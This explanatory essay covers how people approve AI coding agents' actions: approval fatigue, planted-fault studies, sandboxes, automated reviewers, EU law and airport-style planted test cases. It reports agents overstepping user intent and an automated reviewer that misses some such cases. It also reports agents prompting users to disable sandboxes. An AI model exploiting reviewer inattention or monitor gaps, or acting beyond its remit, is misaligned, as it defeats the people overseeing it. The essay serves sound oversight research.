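In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's widely used coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of its permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

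Neither figure shows that people had stopped reading, because if 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a careful reviewer will also accept 97. Anthropic grants that most of the commands were probably routine, but takes the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, the tendency to accept prompts unread after many harmless ones. It points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. But people can also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way, and they seldom have such preferences about a single command.

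Users also hand over more control as they gain experience. New users let the agent approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the share at over 40 per cent by about 750 sessions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes the increase as small.

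So experienced users tend to switch from a setup where the agent waits if they say nothing to one where it goes ahead. They may have become careless or learned which tasks the agent handles well. Part of the difference may also arise because people who dislike the tool rarely reach 750 sessions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. This matters for any product that stops asking for permission after a run of approvals.

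### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Acceptance rates would be more informative if researchers knew which requests should have been refused. For Anthropic's August report, a research vendor paid 1,053 people to do coding work in a test environment. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 people (13.6 per cent) refused it.

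Users refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains some of this decline. But each person saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the vendor fixed the command's position in advance, the people who clicked fastest would have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts before it appeared, which could also have lowered the late figure.

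The early figure is more worrying than the decline, because about five out of six people accepted the command even when they had seen few prompts. Tiredness during the session therefore can't explain most of the failures. If everyone had stayed as alert as the early group, the overall share who refused the command would have risen only from 13.6 to about 17 per cent. Participants may already have been in the habit of accepting prompts at work, or may not have understood the command. They may also have cared less because the computer and the project weren't theirs. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was presenting an automated reviewer that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

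### What the prompt tells the reviewer

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied the content of the prompt instead. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name looked fine, but the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows.

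Each volunteer used one of four prompts. The first gave only a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but gathered the important ones into a statement of what the action would do.

| Prompt | Harmful requests accepted | Harmless requests accepted | Median time per decision |
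|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

When shown the short description, people accepted more than half of the harmful requests because they lacked the facts they needed. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, since they made only 12 decisions and spent about 15 seconds on each.

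Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but once the researchers adjusted for other factors, the rate of harmful acceptances was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the statement may have made no further difference.

The earlier calculation about drowsy drivers can also be used to measure how much a click proves. With the short description, people were 0.6 times as likely to accept a harmful request as a harmless one. When the consequence was stated, the ratio fell to 0.28, so an acceptance was considerably better evidence that the request was safe. In both cases a click was far stronger evidence than a press of the pedal, for which the ratio was assumed to be 0.97, though these volunteers had nothing to do except review requests.

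Better prompts take longer to read. At the median times in the table, 100 short prompts would take 27 minutes and 100 of the best ones would take 55. A developer might accept the extra time for a few requests a day, but surely not for every command.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

If attention runs out, asking about more actions could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a mathematical model and a simulation, not a study of people. The model gives the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action as

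r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is perfect for the first C requests. After that the chance falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer gets there after 65 requests.

Turan applied this to 125 possible actions by a coding agent. A program scored each action for risk, allowed those below a threshold and sent the rest to the simulated reviewer. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, sending every action let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64 per cent of the actions let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72 per cent.

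Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The best rates also depend heavily on the examples. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions, about two thirds, as deserving a person's approval or an outright block. The share is presumably much smaller in ordinary work, so the best rate would be lower too.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. The testers in Anthropic's study caught about 17 per cent early in their sessions. If real reviewers perform similarly, reducing the number of prompts will help less than the model predicts, and better information may help more.

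### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

Professionals outside software have also signed off on automated decisions too quickly to have read anything. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on some claims with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. If they didn't match, a company doctor signed the refusal, often in a batch with many others and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

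That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and the signatures made it look as though a doctor had done so. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and didn't deny anybody care, because it took place after treatment.

Nobody can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds, however alert they are. These doctors saw the conclusion first and could sign in bulk, so nothing prompted them to do the extra work of reading the file. Their approvals resulted from this process rather than from the drift into inattention that affects a driver on a long night run.

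### Asking less often

One way to reduce prompts is to limit what an agent can do without asking. In a sandbox, the operating system restricts the files and network addresses that the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a version in which Claude Code could freely change files in its working folder and connect to approved servers. The user saw a prompt only if it tried to go further. Anthropic later reported that this cut prompts by 84 per cent. A user who would have seen 100 prompts would then see 16, and could spend 33 seconds on each in about nine minutes.

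The 84 per cent refers to prompts, not damage. An agent can still ruin anything inside the sandbox, including the project it is working on. Sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as running a program's tests, and the agent then offers to try again without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. A poor fit between the sandbox and the work was a factor in 41 of their reports. Anthropic had another problem with a product that runs inside a sealed virtual machine, which also prevented companies' security software from monitoring the agent.

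Users can also approve an agent's plan instead of each step. A user can weigh one plan properly, and the 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that many do. But the agent may later depart from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents go beyond the task while staying within their permissions. The train driver at Kereone relied on a plan in much the same way, having checked the day's bulletin and expected a clear run.

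Many designers prefer to ask for approval only when an action can't be undone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. It blocks some outright, allows the low-risk ones and leaves the rest to a person. This directs the user's attention to the actions where a mistake would do the most harm, but only if the system sorts them correctly. Software often sorts commands by their text, but the same program can be harmless or destructive depending on how the agent uses it. This weakness contributed to 52 of the 290 reports.

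Zhong and colleagues suggest making more actions reversible. Their experimental file system keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them in a final review. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject it. The system still has to ask before an agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. And a user who faces one long list of changes at the end may well accept it unread, as Cigna's doctors did with their batches.

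### Letting another program review the actions

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have by default used a second model to check riskier actions and block those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent consults the user. If it is running where there is no user to consult, it shuts down, much as a train stops when its driver does not respond. Cursor's *Auto-review* describes a similar system in another coding agent, where only about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted.

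The automated reviewer also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's tests in March, it missed 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The company advised against using it in place of careful human review of important systems. Its August report compared manually and automatically approved sessions among real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manual sessions and 2.4 per cent of the automated ones. This favours the automated reviewer, but users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

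Wang and colleagues doubt that a program can replace the user's judgement, because it has no access to wishes the user hasn't stated. They add that none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model to check actions against the user's intentions. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's description of its reviewer, published in March, a month before the survey's cut-off date. But Anthropic's own results support their main point. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

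### What a plain click is still good for

A click is reasonable proof that somebody is there, so an agent that waits for an answer can't work through the night with nobody present.

The prompt also gives users a chance to object, and they reject 3 per cent of prompts. Some of the 52 cases in Anthropic's test existed only because an employee had said no. In the August experiment, people refused six dangerous commands that the automated reviewer would have allowed. Only the automated reviewer caught another 800, but a company could use both.

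A request for approval also pauses the agent. During the pause, even a user who doesn't understand the command may notice that the agent is working in the wrong folder.

Finally, approvals leave a record of who accepted what and when, which helps after something has gone wrong. But the record can mislead, because it may show that a user approved "python3 setup.py" without showing that the prompt gave the user no way to judge the command. A company could then blame the user for a decision they lacked the information to make.

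### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to score borrowers. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, to 2 August 2028. Most coding agents aren't high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 wouldn't cover most of the prompts described above.

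None of this requires evidence that an overseer was paying attention when approving a particular decision. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but such a person can still approve a decision without reading it. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the system's log must identify them. A second check should catch some errors, but the log doesn't show whether either person looked closely. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require at every decision.

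Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted solely automated decisions that have serious effects on people. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities say that an organisation can't avoid these rules by adding token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signed refusals without opening the files would presumably fail this test. Britain wrote a similar requirement of "meaningful human involvement" into statute in 2025.

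In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, advises organisations to monitor how often human reviewers accept or reject a system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated under data protection law.

This puts the burden of proof on the organisation, where it probably belongs. But a high rate of agreement is ambiguous here, as it is in Claude Code, because a reviewer should nearly always agree with a very accurate system. Recording the time spent on each case would help to expose the worst practices, such as those at Cigna, where doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per case and so can't have been reading the files. It wouldn't confirm that slower reviewers were reading them, even at an average of two minutes.

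## Measuring supervision with planted test cases

An organisation can check whether its reviewers are reading by planting a case it knows to be faulty and seeing whether they catch it. A reviewer who accepts everything out of habit will miss it. Many airports now use this method every day, but the idea is older than airport security screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about people who monitor radar.

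### A gun that exists only on the screen

Airports call the method threat image projection. Screeners look at X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, and the system adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to a few of them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, and Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe what happens next:

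- If the screener suspects a threat, they press a button.
- If the threat was a projected one, a message tells them so. They then examine the bag again without it, since the bag could also contain a real weapon.
- If the system had projected nothing, a message tells them that too, and staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.
- If the screener doesn't react to a projected threat within a set time, a message tells them that they missed it.

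The system records each hit and miss. European rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise people according to their scores.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted cases shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these cases with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which somebody tried to take a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted threats also caught more real ones. On average, screeners passed 79 per cent of the covert tests. Based on the published odds ratio, a screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the planted cases would pass roughly 85 per cent.

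The score is therefore related to how well screeners detect real threats, but it overstates their performance. They caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones, so a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean that a screener would find 90 per cent of real weapons. An earlier comparison by Mitroff and colleagues (2017) found a modest correlation between detection of projected and real threats in one data set and none in another.

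Scores at this airport rose over the four years. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport replaced only about a tenth of them each year. There is some evidence of a real benefit elsewhere. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't.

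### Why people miss what they rarely see

Real weapons are extremely rare in baggage, and rarity itself makes people more likely to miss them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for a target in arrays of objects, somewhat like the contents of a bag. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the arrays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one array in 100 did. They could look for as long as they liked, so this effect differs from the decline in detection that occurs when people watch for brief signals over a long period. Wolfe and colleagues thought that people who keep answering "no" correctly start to give up the search sooner.

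In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) ran a similar experiment in which 20 people looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to take back their previous answer.

| Arrays containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
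| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many people who missed a rare tool had evidently seen it, but had pressed "no" before they could stop themselves. Their mistake looks like the automatic response that keeps a train driver's foot moving on the pedal. But it can't explain every miss. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite work in which letting people correct their answers didn't help with harder searches.

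Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in their work only from about 0.3 per cent to 1 per cent. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. They knew the laboratory session was a study, which may have changed how they read, but people probably take at least as much care over patients they think are real.

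Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they say "yes", but their ability to tell a target from something harmless hardly changes. The average shift towards saying "no" was large, although probably somewhat overstated, because the smaller studies tended to report the biggest shifts.

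### What planting does to the search

Planted cases make targets seem more common. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained one. Adding 50 planted displays, all with a T, raised the share to 25 per cent, and the students found more of the Ts in the original displays.

In a second experiment, participants looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the planted displays, which may explain the result. Screeners at an airport that plants mostly guns may therefore get better at finding guns but not other threats.

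Becker and colleagues found that planted cases helped students even without feedback, but that feedback improved their performance further. It may have motivated them, or shown them targets they would otherwise never have known about. However, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer increases the shift towards caution, probably because nearly all of it confirms that nothing was there. The airport system avoids most of this problem because screeners get no message when they correctly pass an ordinary bag.

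More hits can come with more false alarms. Chen and Howe used students and simulated images to test whether a clinic could replace the second reader of each mammogram with a large number of planted cases. They planted so many that 44 per cent of the images contained a target, which takes about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones. In their more realistic experiment, the students found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and showed no convincing improvement in telling images with targets from images without them. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

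False alarms were very rare in Becker and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because people who look straight at a T don't mistake it for anything else. When targets are ambiguous, as many tumours are, planting may mostly make people more willing to say "yes". Anyone who uses the method should count false alarms too, because a screener who flags every bag will catch every planted gun. Evans and colleagues could count them because half of their planted cases were normal.

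### How many planted cases are enough?

Suppose a reviewer has caught every planted case so far. If their true catch rate were 90 per cent, the chance of catching n cases in a row would be 0.9 to the power n. For 29 cases that is about 0.047. A reviewer with a true rate of 90 per cent or less would therefore manage such a run less than 5 per cent of the time, so 29 catches without a miss support, at 95 per cent confidence, a catch rate above 90 per cent. The same calculation gives the figures for other numbers of cases:

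| Planted cases, all caught | Catch rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 5% |
| 5 | above about 55% |
| 10 | above about 74% |
| 29 | above 90% |
| 59 | above 95% |
| 299 | above 99% |

A single miss raises the number of planted cases needed to support a catch rate of 90 per cent from 29 to 46. Requiring a perfect run would be unfair, because a reviewer who catches 95 per cent of faults has only about a 23 per cent chance of getting through 29 cases without a miss.

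The average screener in Buser and colleagues' study saw 345 planted cases in six months, or 29 in a little over two weeks. The 14 radiologists shared 50 planted cancers in nine months, fewer than four each, so one radiologist would need about six years to see 29. The hospital could estimate how many cancers the group was missing but could learn almost nothing about any one radiologist.

Comparing people takes even more cases. Buser and colleagues calculated how many each screener needed for a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Researchers recommend at least this level when a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. The number needed rose from 159 in the first half-year to 324 in the last, because most screeners were by then doing well and their scores had bunched together. 82 per cent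 of screeners hadn't seen that many.

A few planted cases a day also cannot show whether somebody was attentive at a particular moment, but one planted case is still much better evidence than one press of a pedal. Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 90 per cent of planted cases, an inattentive one catches 50 per cent, and 5 per cent of reviewers are inattentive. A catch lowers the chance that the reviewer is inattentive from 5 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and a miss raises it to 21 per cent. In the earlier example, one response to the vigilance device barely changed the chance that a driver was drowsy.

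### Objections

People may learn to recognise the tests. Security officers in Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* thought that about a third of one airport's projected images looked unrealistic. A screener could score well by noticing that an image looks artificial instead of finding the weapon. Airports can reduce this risk by using complete pictures of bags with a weapon already packed inside, which staff can check in advance, and by replacing images that nearly everybody catches. None of the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study reported recognising a planted case, presumably because the mammograms were real ones from other patients.

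Some screeners may also wrongly infer that a suspicious bag is safe when the system indicates that it contained no test image. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, partly to keep screeners expecting real threats.

Planted cases may not resemble the failures that matter, and this objection is harder to answer. A catch rate applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that planting them may not improve detection of other kinds. People can also miss rare items far more often than common ones. In a smartphone game about baggage screening, players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most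 Likely to Be Missed*. An organisation can vary its planted cases and copy them from past accidents, but it can't plant faults that nobody has thought of.

Planted test cases add only a modest amount of work if the aim is only to measure supervision. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the system added a test threat to 2.9 per cent of bags, far fewer than the 71 per 100 in Chen and Howe's design.

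A planted fault can also do harm if nobody removes it. A gun projected onto the X-ray image of a bag is harmless because it exists only on the screen. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and kept them out of official reports, and a radiologist who tried to file an abnormal result learned then that the case was a test. A company that plants a bug in working software has to remove it whether or not the reviewer finds it. It is safer to change only what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did in its test of approval prompts. The reviewer must then see the true version, as the screener sees the bag again, or they will have approved something they never looked at.

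### Testing people who check AI output

A test Anthropic published in August 2026 applied the method to people who supervise AI. Each person received only one planted command, so the test measured the group rather than individuals.

Researchers have also used known cases to study doctors who work with AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied second readers of mammograms using images from 220 patients, which included 95 known cancers. The AI had missed eight of these. Those eight reveal the most about supervision, because a second reader who simply agreed with the AI would get the other 87 right. But even catching all eight would be evidence only for a catch rate above about 69 per cent. Planting mistakes is useful because, as the AI improves, it becomes harder to collect enough real ones to test readers.

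Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents, and suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. They haven't tested the proposal. A break is a minor interruption, so one miss may justify it. Retraining after one miss would be hard to justify, because the reviewer in the example above would probably still be attentive.

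### Reading time and rejection rate

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest signs that an organisation can find in its ordinary records. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Reviewers may disagree with the agent less often as they tire, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to collect because they don't require planted test cases.

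Reading time can expose reviews as hasty as those at Cigna, but it is otherwise weak evidence. Fleck and Mitroff found that people had been answering about a quarter of a second faster before a miss than before a hit, a difference that no manager would notice in one person's reviews. Making people slow down doesn't necessarily help either. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets, including forcing slower responses, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

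Rejection rates, like the approval rates for Claude Code, mean little unless the organisation knows how many outputs were faulty. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI outputs are faulty. A careful reviewer who rejects 18 of them and 10 good outputs has the same 2.8 per cent rejection rate as a careless reviewer who rejects 4 of them and 24 good outputs. A falling rate could mean that the reviewer is tiring or that the AI is improving. Planted cases of constant difficulty can help to distinguish the two. If reviewers reject less but still catch as many planted faults, the AI has probably improved.

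Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start changing their behaviour to score well. A reviewer can leave a page open to lengthen the reading time, or reject a few harmless outputs to look critical. Neither trick would improve the reviewer's score on planted faults if the organisation also counts false alarms, though a reviewer might still learn to recognise the tests.
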